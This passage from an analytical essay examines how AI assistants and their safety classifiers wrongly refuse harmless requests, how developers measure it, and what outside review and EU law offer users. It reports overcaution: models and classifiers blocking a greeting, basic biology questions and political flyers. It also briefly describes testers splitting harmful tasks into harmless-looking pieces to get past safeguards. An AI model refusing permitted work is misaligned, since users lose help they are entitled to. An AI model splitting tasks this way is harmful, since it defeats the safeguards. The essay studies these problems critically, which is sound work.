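(Fable 5.2 followed in November, with a card of its own that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through.)

Opus 5 refused nearly 70 times as often on OR-Bench-Hard, even without counting the classifier. Anthropic's prompts must be much easier, or its "declined to engage" criterion must be much narrower than Jordan's, which counts offering to do a different task as a refusal. A score of zero leaves no room for improvement, so Anthropic's test is now about as saturated as XSTest.

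A larger gap is that Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards, including the classifiers. This helps explain how Anthropic could report "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 in June 2026, in the same week that a reporter asked the product "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. The safeguards missing from the tests had blocked the question, rather than the model itself.

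The card is also better because it reports missed harms alongside refusals. On a matching set of harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 on its own gave some harmful help 5.3 percent of the time. Claude.ai's instructions cut that to about 0.5 percent and raised wrongful refusals from zero to 0.34 percent. That seems a good trade-off, and readers can judge it only because Anthropic published both rates.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers on defensive programming. It sampled real cyber-related sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as repairing a known flaw, and measured how many its classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is probably the most useful design, because the denominator is harmless work that people actually did. But users of a stronger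 model may bring harder tasks, so their rate could differ.

Those results depend on what "false positive" means. In the September card, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that a wider safety margin will keep blocking some benign requests. In its August post on biology, Anthropic counted requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Under the September definition, a developer can reduce its false positives to zero without changing what the classifier blocks, by saying that it intended to block all of those requests.

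Comparing two versions of one model avoids the problem of definitions. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to vetted users with looser safeguards, so any gap between their scores should come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The lost points measure what the user loses rather than the number of refusals, because one block in the middle of a long task can spoil all of it or make no difference.

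Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

### "Less than 5% of sessions"

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This figure comes from real use, so no benchmark could supply it. It counted every fallback, rightful or wrongful, so the share of sessions with a wrongful one could have been anything below 5%. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* misread the figure, as Anthropic had made no such admission about greetings.

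Counting by session also affects the reported rate, because a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with thirty. If a typical session had 20 requests and blocks occurred at random, a rate of 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, though the first is about twenty times the second.

The bigger difficulty is that an average over sessions, like an overall false-positive rate, can hide what happens to one group. Suppose that a million sessions include 20,000 by biologists:

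| | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 3% | 29,400 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 4.7% | 47,400 |

The claim of "less than 5%" holds even though nine out of ten of these biologists' sessions end up with a weaker model. Any group that accounts for less than 5 percent of sessions could get a fallback every time without pushing the overall rate to 5 percent, as long as other users got few enough. If fallbacks for these biologists fell by 85 percent, the cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August, the overall rate would only fall from 4.7 to 3.2 percent.

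The table is invented, but it somewhat resembles the launch, when Anthropic at first had Fable 5 fall back on almost all biology queries. Fallbacks also affected programming work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers saw fallback rates that varied greatly between tests and reached 100 percent on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard on AI research affected 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. This was an average of the same sort. If those organisations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30 percent of their requests. They were probably heavy users, which would make the true share lower, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate it.

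A fallback rate can also improve because people give up. A biologist who finds that Fable always falls back to Opus will eventually open Opus directly. Fable's statistics then no longer include those sessions, so the published rate falls even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### What complaints can add

User reports can't show how often assistants wrongly refuse, because they don't include the total number of requests. The people whose complaints reach a newspaper also tend to have a following or a title. But user reports are still the quickest way to find a mistake that no one thought to test for. For example, The Register reported a blocked "hello!", which no benchmark of alarming-sounding prompts would have contained.

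Users are less reliable about causes. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after being withdrawn, many people insisted that Anthropic had made the model stupider. paddo recounts that an outside testing firm took about a day to establish that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. So a developer should treat a wave of complaints as a reason to draw a sample, not as a count of errors.

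### Who gets refused

The evidence on professions is the strongest because developers have said publicly which subjects they block. Biologists and security engineers get most of the wrongful blocks from classifiers, and they also have the most to gain from a strong model in those subjects.

The best evidence on personal identity is older and weaker. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Christian, and then gave them simple labelling tasks. The models refused 14.7 percent of the time on average when asked to rate how offensive a text was, and 1.4 percent of the time when asked to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

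The models refused an average of 14.7 percent of requests across tasks with a Black persona, 12.3 percent with a white one and about 8.3 percent with a Muslim one, compared with 4.3 percent for a man and 4.2 percent for an able-bodied person. The high figure for white personas suggests that mentioning any race made many of these models more likely to refuse.

The choice of model affected refusals far more than the persona did. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87 percent of requests and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Persona effects mostly shrank as models improved, although Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

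All 16 models are small or medium-sized and well behind current assistants. The experiment also varied the persona each model adopted, which may not predict how a model treats a user who mentions being Muslim or transgender. The results give developers a reason to check whether their assistants treat users differently, but they don't show that today's assistants do.

The lack of separate results for each language is an even bigger gap. Anthropic tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but pools the results in its over-refusal table. If Fable 5.1 refused nothing in six of these languages and 2.4 percent of prompts in the seventh, and each language had the same number of prompts, the pooled rate would be the 0.34 percent that Anthropic reports. The company must have the separate figures and could publish them with almost no extra work.

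### A refusal report

Developers could publish a regular report that avoids most of these problems. The example below covers one month of an imaginary assistant, and **every number in it is invented**. A request is "forbidden" if the developer's written policy rules it out. A block is wrongful if the policy would have allowed an answer without the safety margin. Blocks include switches to a weaker model.

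| | Biology and medicine | Cybersecurity | Everything else | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 94,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Stopped by a classifier on the input | 200,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Refused by the model | 20,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Cut off by a filter on the output | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrongful share of blocks | 80% | 60% | 50% | 64% |
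| Wrongful blocks, total | 184,000 | 96,000 | 105,000 | 385,000 |
| Wrongful blocks inside the safety margin | 138,000 | 48,000 | 0 | 186,000 |
| False-positive rate | 4.7% | 5.0% | 0.11% | 0.39% |
| Forbidden requests answered | 4,000 | 16,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| Share of forbidden requests answered | 8% | 20% | 30% | 23% |

The first four rows are counts from the developer's logs, though someone first has to detect the model's own refusals, using a method such as judges like Jordan's. The rest are estimates from random samples. Reviewers check 3,500 blocks in each subject, enough to estimate the wrongful share to within about two percentage points. A further sample of answered requests, weighted towards suspicious ones, provides the estimate of missed harms.

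The imaginary developer would learn where to start reducing wrongful refusals. In biology, the classifier does most of the blocking and three-quarters of the wrongful blocks are deliberate, so the company has to decide whether it still needs such a wide safety margin. In the last subject column, the model does most of the refusing and none of the wrongful refusals are deliberate, so the remedy is better training.

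The second part of the report gives results by user group:

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 60,000,000 | 180,000 | 0.30% |
| In other languages | 39,720,000 | 205,000 | 0.52% |
| From hospital and university accounts (also counted above) | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4.0% |

A real report would list each major language. Institutional accounts are a rough stand-in for profession, but the developer already knows which accounts are institutional, so it doesn't need to ask users about their jobs.

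The last part deals with the time to correction. A refusal counts as corrected when someone sends the same request again under the same conditions and gets a full answer:

| Wrongful blocks reported by users | |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 12,000 |
| Confirmed as wrongful | 7,800 |
| Corrected within seven days | 2,340 (30%) |
| Median time to correction | 19 days |

A table showing how long wrongful refusals take to correct would be the most embarrassing one for a developer to publish, and perhaps the most useful. A developer can achieve a short time to correction only by fixing wrongful refusals, whereas its false-positive rate may be low just because its users make requests that are easy to judge.

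### Privacy and help to attackers

As with appeals, someone has to look at people's private conversations to decide which blocks were wrongful. This intrudes on users' privacy, but developers' existing practices already involve most of that intrusion. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly, it says, to identify and reduce false positives, and it logs every time a person looks at the data. For its tests of vulnerability finding, it had a language model grade samples of real traffic and combined the results in a way meant to preserve privacy. The specimen report could be produced the same way, with people checking a small subset to see how often the grader is wrong. The developer should leave out any group so small that a reader could guess who was in it.

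Some independent testers responded to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule by withholding their private test questions from Fable 5, which left outsiders with fewer ways to count its refusals. A developer that doesn't want to store conversations could have a second model judge a random sample of blocks as they happen and keep only the tallies. But nobody could recheck those judgements, so the figures would be somewhat less trustworthy.

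Attackers are the other worry, but they would gain little from the report. By sending a few dozen requests, they could find out for themselves that one in five forbidden cybersecurity requests gets through, and a monthly percentage wouldn't show which wording worked. Anthropic has published much more revealing material. Its Fable 5.1 card describes how outside testers divided attacks into harmless-looking pieces, got those pieces from Fable in separate requests, and relied on a weaker model for the dangerous steps.

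The objection is stronger for narrow subjects. If a table showed that a developer misses 40 percent of forbidden questions about one family of pathogens, attackers would know where its safeguards are weak. For such subjects, the developer could publish its figures on wrongful blocks and give the figures on missed harms only to a regulator or an outside auditor. The figures on wrongful blocks are much safer to publish, since an attacker gains very little from knowing how many nurses a classifier has wrongly blocked.

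## Review by outside bodies and the reach of EU law

Outsiders can count an assistant's refusals but cannot reverse them. On platforms, outside bodies can review some decisions. Facebook users who lose an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board to take their case. Users in the European Union can also go to a dispute body, a certified organisation that reviews platform decisions under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA).

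| | Oversight Board | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Which disputes it takes | The few it selects | Any within its scope |
| Effect of a ruling | Binds Meta on that post | Binds nobody |
| Power over the rules | Can recommend changes, which Meta must answer | None under Article 21 |
| Who pays | Meta, through a trust | Mainly the platform, through fees |

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has 20 members from a range of countries and professions, who judge Meta's decisions against international human rights law. They can therefore fault a rule as well as how Meta applied it, whereas an internal reviewer would uphold a removal that correctly applied a bad rule.

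The Board needs this wider power because it hears so few cases. A panel of 20 can correct only a tiny share of Meta's wrongful removals by ruling on individual posts, but a recommendation can affect many more. The Board made at least eleven recommendations in the case about an Instagram post on Abdullah Öcalan, including the one on notices. In another, it asked Meta to publish how many government removal requests cited the company's Community Standards and how many cited national law. The Board made related requests in cases about a shared Al Jazeera post and UK drill music, which suggests that one request was not enough.

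Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this figure doesn't show how many changes Meta made.

Meta funds the Board, which raises doubts about the Board's independence. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, and trustees separate from Meta decide how to spend it, so Meta can't take it back after an unwelcome ruling. This protects the Board less well in the long run, because the trust will eventually need more money and Meta is the most likely source.

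The Board's reach has also grown slowly. It first took up Meta's approach to disabling accounts, the most severe penalty for users, in the second half of 2025, about five years after it started work. The share of cases in which it overrules Meta would be a poor guide to Meta's accuracy, since the Board picks hard and important cases.

### Disputes that any user can bring

Article 21 gives users a right to outside review. In the text published by the Council of the EU, anyone who could complain to a platform under Article 20 may choose any certified dispute body, apparently without complaining to the platform first. They can still go to court at any stage.

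A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years. The body must be independent of platforms and users and know the subject, and its members' pay must not depend on who wins. It has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

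On these terms it costs a user almost nothing to bring a weak case, and a body that users can choose has some incentive to build a reputation for siding with them. The rule on pay removes only part of that incentive, because a body that handles more cases still collects more fees. But platforms have a much stronger protection because a dispute body cannot impose its decision on them. The law requires platforms only to "engage, in good faith".

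### Appeals Centre Europe

The fullest figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is a dispute body for users of Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received over 24,000 disputes that year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The rest did not include enough information or concerned subjects the Centre does not handle, such as hacked accounts and copyright.

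The Centre checks whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds. So, like an internal appeal, it can correct a decision that misapplied a rule, but it generally can't fix a bad rule.

By the end of March 2026 the Centre had made 10,285 decisions. Where it saw the content, it overruled the platform 1,714 times (59 percent) and agreed with it 1,193 times. In the other 7,378 cases, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content.

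The headline rate of 59 percent excludes default decisions, which the Centre made without seeing the content. Counting them as wins for users would raise the rate to 88 percent, but that would be misleading because nobody examined those cases. If the Centre had seen the content every time, the rate could have been anywhere from 17 percent, if platforms were right in every default case, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in every one. A platform could also lower its published rate by sending only the cases it expected to win, though the figures don't show that any platform does this.

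The rate also mixes very different complaints:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| To get a post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

About three-quarters of the decisions behind the 59 percent concerned posts that a platform had left up, so they were disputes about false negatives. More than 1,000 of these decisions came from cases brought by three civil society groups that report hateful posts, and the Centre sided with the groups 68 percent of the time. The 52 percent for removed posts and the 35 percent for suspended accounts are more useful for comparing platforms with assistants, though the 35 percent rests on very few cases.

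The missing evidence is mostly a problem for users whose posts were removed. If a post is still up and the platform sends nothing for 30 days, the Centre can open the link and see the post. A link to a removed post no longer works, so the user depends on the platform to provide the content. Platforms failed to do so in about two-thirds of the decisions on removed posts.

Platforms hardly ever sent the content in disputes about suspended accounts. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said that they could not find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. In some cases they argued that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, an argument the Centre rejects. Finding one decisive post may be difficult when a company closed an account over a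 pattern of behaviour, but a company that cannot show why it closed an account is in a weak position to insist that it was right.

Few people use the Centre. TikTok received 15.4 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025, while the Centre received 1,738 eligible disputes about TikTok in a whole year. Eligible disputes rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre says that platforms do too little to tell users that dispute bodies exist, although Article 21 requires platforms to make this information easy to find. TikTok told a network of dispute bodies that it expected to direct users to them more clearly by the end of 2025, but did not answer when the network followed up in December.

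### Whether platforms follow the rulings

Platforms sometimes comply with non-binding rulings. A Czech photographer of artistic nudes went to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 after Facebook removed a picture with the nipples blurred. The Centre found that Meta's rules allowed the picture for adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026. TikTok also complied with a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended over a post that was not hate speech.

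The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' disputes and knows of only "a handful" that they carried out. Platforms rejected the others or did not reply. Most of these decisions would have required a platform to remove something, so compliance may be better with decisions to restore a post or an account. Nobody can check this because the Centre does not receive consistent information on what platforms do with its decisions.

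Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to report the share of disputes in which they implemented the dispute body's decision. These decisions aren't binding, but ignoring them can still embarrass a company, though only if someone counts how often it does so.

Speed is the other limit, as the Centre took 65 days on average. That may be tolerable for a photographer who wants a picture restored, but a nurse who asked an assistant about a painkiller needed the answer during the shift.

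### The Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board has applied a different kind of outside review to AI models. In a study published in July 2026, which grew out of its cases on government pressure, the Board examined whether models refuse more often to criticise governments that punish criticism.

In March 2026 the researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place they picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. They sent every model seven prompts about each target, five times per prompt. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical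 reasons.

Software sorted the 13,524 replies into refusals and answers. On a test sample of 390 replies that people had also labelled, the software matched the human verdict 97 percent of the time. The refusal rates were:

| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical material: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion: has the target done a good job, are there good reasons to protest, should I support it | 41% | 41% |
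| Violence: an argument justifying it, a limerick depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

Only the first row shows a real difference. After allowing for variation between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The range around that estimate is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because there were only ten places, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

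Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers that the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand. In one refusal, it said it could not produce such material about "any political figure, regardless of country".

Models refused nearly all the requests about violence wherever the target was, as one would expect if developers had deliberately trained them on that subject. The Board thinks the more consistent behaviour probably comes from such training, and that some of the uneven behaviour may come from weaker associations that models picked up from their training data rather than from a rule anyone wrote.

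When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that a user should support the government if it was permissive, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest if it was restrictive. Many of the answers against protesting in restrictive places were apparently warnings about what happens to protesters rather than deference to dictators, since 57 percent came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places.

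### How far to trust the result

That concern for safety also complicates the main finding. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" the place concerned, which suggests the user is there. The researchers were in Australia, but the models had no obvious way to detect that. Somebody in Saudi Arabia could go to prison for a flyer against the Crown Prince, so some refusals may reflect training to protect users rather than the influence of Saudi law. The refusals may still have been wrongful, because a warning would have dealt with the danger without withholding the flyer. The cause matters for the remedy, and repeating the test with "I'm in Brisbane" in the prompt would help identify it.

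Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet the Board's figures imply that models refused about 24 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwanese targets, compared with about 11 percent for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain the higher rate. The models may have learned to treat anything politically sensitive as risky, in which case restrictive laws are only one of several causes of refusals.

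The published results for individual models are also unreliable. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material, but a table shows it refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan. Somebody seems to have swapped several models' names. This doesn't affect the comparison of 14 with 34 percent, because an average over all ten models doesn't depend on which name goes with which figure.

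The Board lists further limits. It used a small number of prompts, all in English, and did not test the apps that most people use. It tested the models without added filters, so the results do not cover the kind of classifier that stopped the nurse. It does not claim to know why the models refused. Developers often replace their models, so the percentages from March 2026 may not hold for current ones.

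The Board is funded by Meta and tests Meta's competitors, which gives readers reason to suspect bias. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned an independent review from a consultancy, Duco Advisors. Meta's own model, Llama 4 Maverick, did not perform especially well. It wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and refused every one against Xi Jinping.

In *Chilling Political Dissent*, a comment published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, Calvert (2026) welcomed the study. Calvert highlighted the 45 percent refusal rate for China and argued that anyone who defends free speech should take the findings seriously. Calvert also compared the study with a proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission, which worries about AI companies secretly building ideology into their models, though all but one of its examples are hypothetical. Calvert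 has a point that the Board at least collected data, but does not mention the problem with the flyer prompt.

### What the Board asked developers to do

The Board recommends that AI companies:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training onwards;
- publish a policy for government demands that conflict with human rights law;
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or shaped an answer, and name the place and the restriction;
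- look for speech restrictions that their models have learned by accident, and report and remedy them;
- describe their safety measures to business customers in standard documents such as system cards.

The recommendation on notice is the hardest to carry out. A developer can report a government request because it has a record of one, but it has no record of a tendency to refuse that a model learned from its training data. The model's own explanation is also unreliable, as the Board stresses. The developer would first have to find the pattern by testing, which makes the fourth recommendation more urgent.

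None of the five would let a user appeal a refusal. The study found a pattern across thousands of replies but did not rule on any individual case. The developers also have no duty to respond to the Board, whereas Meta must respond when the Board makes recommendations about Facebook.

### What outside review of refusals could be

Account bans at AI companies would suit a dispute body fairly well. The user's loss is lasting, so a ruling after two months is still useful, and a ban at OpenAI raises much the same questions as a ban at Facebook. These cases would probably have the same trouble over evidence, because an AI developer that banned someone over a pattern of suspicious prompts would have to show the pattern to an outsider.

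Evidence is easier to get for single refusals, because the user usually still has the question and the reply and can hand over both without the developer's help. The reviewer can also send the question again. A default ruling would seldom be necessary unless something the user can't see triggered the refusal, as may have happened with the blocked "hello!". The reviewer would then need the developer to disclose the classifier's input.

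The volume of disputes is a bigger obstacle. The specimen refusal report used a hypothetical figure of 385,000 wrongful blocks in one month. If users took 3 percent of them to a dispute body, that body would receive about 11,500 disputes a month, more than Appeals Centre Europe decided in a year. Most of those users would no longer need the answer by the time the body ruled.

An outside body could review a few representative refusals, as the Board does with posts, or test for patterns, as it did with the ten models. Testing seems the better starting point because it also finds refusals that nobody complained about, but it needs a standard. The Board could use human rights law because the subject was political speech. There is no equally settled standard for how much toxicology information a chatbot should give a nurse, so a reviewer would have to work from the developer's written policy,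 including its safety margin.

### Which EU duties reach an assistant

The DSA could require developers to do some of this, but how much depends on what kind of service an assistant is. The law applies to "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people provide. The three basic types are mere conduits, such as internet providers, which transmit information; caching services, which keep temporary copies to speed up transmission; and hosting services, which store information at a user's request and include online platforms. The law separately defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites.

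The duties that matter to someone refused are:

| Kind of service | Duties |
|---|---|
| Every intermediary service, including search engines | A contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools; clear terms, applied proportionately; a yearly report on moderation |
| Hosting services | Also a statement of reasons for restrictions |
| Online platforms | Also an internal complaint system and access to dispute bodies |
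| Very large platforms and search engines | Also risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits and data access for researchers |

An online platform has the duties in the first three rows, and a very large one has all four. A very large search engine has those in the first and last rows. The duties in the second and third rows, which are the ones an individual could use, apply to it only if it also counts as a hosting service or a platform.

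The wording of those middle duties fits refusals poorly in any case. In the Council of the EU's text, the rights to reasons and to complain arise when a company restricts something because of information that the user provided. A photo that Instagram removes is information of that kind, but a poem that an assistant declines to write would have come from the model.

An input classifier comes closer, since it screens what the user typed. Articles 17 and 20 also cover decisions to suspend the service "in whole or in part", and a lawyer could argue that blocking a prompt suspends part of the service. That argument seems weak for a single blocked question, but it is more plausible when a user faces extra checks on everything they ask for a period, as OpenAI's users sometimes do.

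### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The Commission's list of designated services gives it 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission had not published the decision itself as of early November, but its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The extra duties apply from January 2027, and the Commission will supervise them together with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

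OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, and an independent auditor will check its work. A tendency to refuse criticism of certain governments would be a natural subject for the assessment, and a regulator could press OpenAI to fix it. The user who wanted the flyer would have no part in that process and, on the face of the text, no right to have the refusal reviewed.

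Even the risk assessment may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are users of its search function and many conversations involve no search. The designation does not appear to separate search from chat. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, so part of a product can fall outside a designation. But the law also requires OpenAI to assess systems "related" to the designated service, and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of these.

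They also expect the designation to let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and to give other researchers a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. With data on real refusals, researchers could check whether the pattern the Oversight Board found in 14,000 test prompts also affects actual users.

### The case for treating ChatGPT as a host

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued for a broader classification in *Between search and platform*, an article published six months before the designation. They accept that ChatGPT is a search engine but say that search engines are themselves hosting services and that ChatGPT is also partly an online platform.

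They argue first from the structure of the law. The DSA calls a search engine an intermediary service and lists only three types of intermediary service, so a search engine must belong to one of the three. They think hosting fits best because search engines store people's queries to personalise results. They add that the EU's governments had proposed a separate place in the list for search engines, which the final text left out. Scholars have not agreed on this point.

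Lorente and Gardhouse next argue that ChatGPT stores information at its users' request. Hacker and colleagues had objected in 2023 that the model, not the user, produces a generative model's text. Lorente and Gardhouse concede this for the answers but not for the prompts. Users write the prompts and expect to find them again in their conversation history, which they argue amounts to an implicit request for storage. That is reasonable, though most people who type a question want an answer and think little about where the question goes.

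Their strongest example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with special instructions and files. The user deliberately stores this material with OpenAI and can publish the result, which OpenAI then makes available to any registered user. This looks very much like an online platform. Using ChatGPT with ordinary prompts does not, because ChatGPT doesn't show them to the public.

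Lorente and Gardhouse are mainly concerned with risk assessments, but their classification would also affect appeals:

| What OpenAI does | ChatGPT as a search engine only | ChatGPT as a host and partly a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a public custom GPT | No DSA right to reasons or appeal | Reasons, complaint, dispute body |
| Bans an account | No DSA right to reasons or appeal | Reasons, and perhaps complaint and dispute body |
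| Refuses or blocks one question | No DSA right to reasons or appeal | Reasons at most, on a generous reading |

The last column is an inference from the articles on reasons and complaints, and a court could disagree. A banned user would have a decent argument, since both articles name account suspensions. Someone refused a single answer would gain very little, even if Lorente and Gardhouse are entirely right.

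The European Commission has so far taken the narrower view. Its announcement describes Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can spread content to the public, and applies the duties for search engines to ChatGPT. The word "hybrid" in the announcement leaves the Commission some room to go further later.

The European Commission's list of services in the law's strictest tier, as updated on November 6, 2026, contains no other stand-alone AI assistant. However, in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers Grok, xAI's model, as part of its supervision of the social network X. Claude is not on the list, so Anthropic does not have to assess the risks of Claude's refusals under the DSA. Whether the lighter duties apply to Claude would depend on the same definitions, applied to each feature.

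## Remedies for one case and for the rule

Even where no law obliges a developer to hear complaints about refusals, it can choose to put its mistakes right. It can do this in four ways:

- restore what the user lost, whether a post, an account or an answer;
- clear any penalty that came with the decision, such as a strike or a period of extra checks;
- compensate the user for what the mistake cost;
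- change the rule or the system so that the mistake stops happening.

Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, give a similar list from human rights practice: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. Satisfaction can simply be an apology, which Anthropic offered for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Pi and Proctor also argue that collecting reports of harm is not redress. Without a route to a remedy, reporting is "useful for analysis but ineffective in addressing the harm already caused", which is largely true of the feedback button under a refusal.

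A company can restore every item that users ask for and still go on making the same mistake, as Meta did with a cartoon.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, showing three officers beating someone on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post sixteen months later, when it had three views and nobody had reported it.

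The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how this happened. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break a rule. Software turns each banked image into a hash, a string of data representing the picture, and checks other posts for matches. Depending on the bank, it can delete a match, put a warning on it or leave it alone. The cartoon was added to a bank for criminal organisations, even though two reviewers had to agree before an image went in. The software then deleted copies of it across the platform.

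Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98 percent. The successful appeals restored the posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software kept treating it as forbidden.

In the case that reached the Board, Meta upheld the removal on appeal, but cited its rule on inciting violence instead of its rule on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that both the original removal and the appeal decision were wrong.

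Meta's system for noticing this kind of error also worked, and the run of successful appeals alerted an engineering team at about the time of the removal. But Meta still had not reviewed the image a month later, when the Board took up the case. It only then restored the remaining copies and canceled the strikes and feature limits that had come with the removals.

We don't know how many people had the cartoon removed and didn't appeal. Meta gave the Board the total but barred it from publishing the figure, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If about 3 percent of users appealed, as at YouTube, 215 appeals would mean roughly 7,000 removals. That is only a guess, but it suggests that correcting the bank early would have helped far more people than the 210 who won their appeals.

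The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images when users often win appeals about them, limit how long the recheck can take, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, partly accepted the recommendation on rechecks. It said some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Reviewers then look at the items again. If the threshold were five successful appeals, the cartoon had forty times that many. Meta also said that for some older banks it pulled out items with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for possible review.

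Meta refused to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that figures for one component would mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case weakens this argument, because a later step corrected the error for 210 people while the bank kept producing it for others.

An AI developer can copy the circuit breaker only in part, because a safety classifier learns a pattern from many examples and has no stored item to delete. The developer could group similar blocked requests and trigger a review when requests from several users in a group turn out to have been wrongly blocked. Lifting the block on the whole group during the review, as Meta does, would be risky because an attacker could appeal five harmless questions about a pathogen to get a harmful sixth one through.

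### Whether appeals can govern decisions made in bulk

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that the usual picture of moderation as a long series of small court cases is wrong. Lawmakers who believe in it keep giving users more rights of appeal, and Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

One argument is that errors are unavoidable at this scale, so a company can only choose which kind it prefers. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) for *The Sunday Show*, Douek guessed that Facebook had made some 300,000 removal decisions since the interview began. The argument seems plainly right, and it applies to any classifier whose scores for harmless and harmful requests overlap, but it shows only that appeals can't fix every error.

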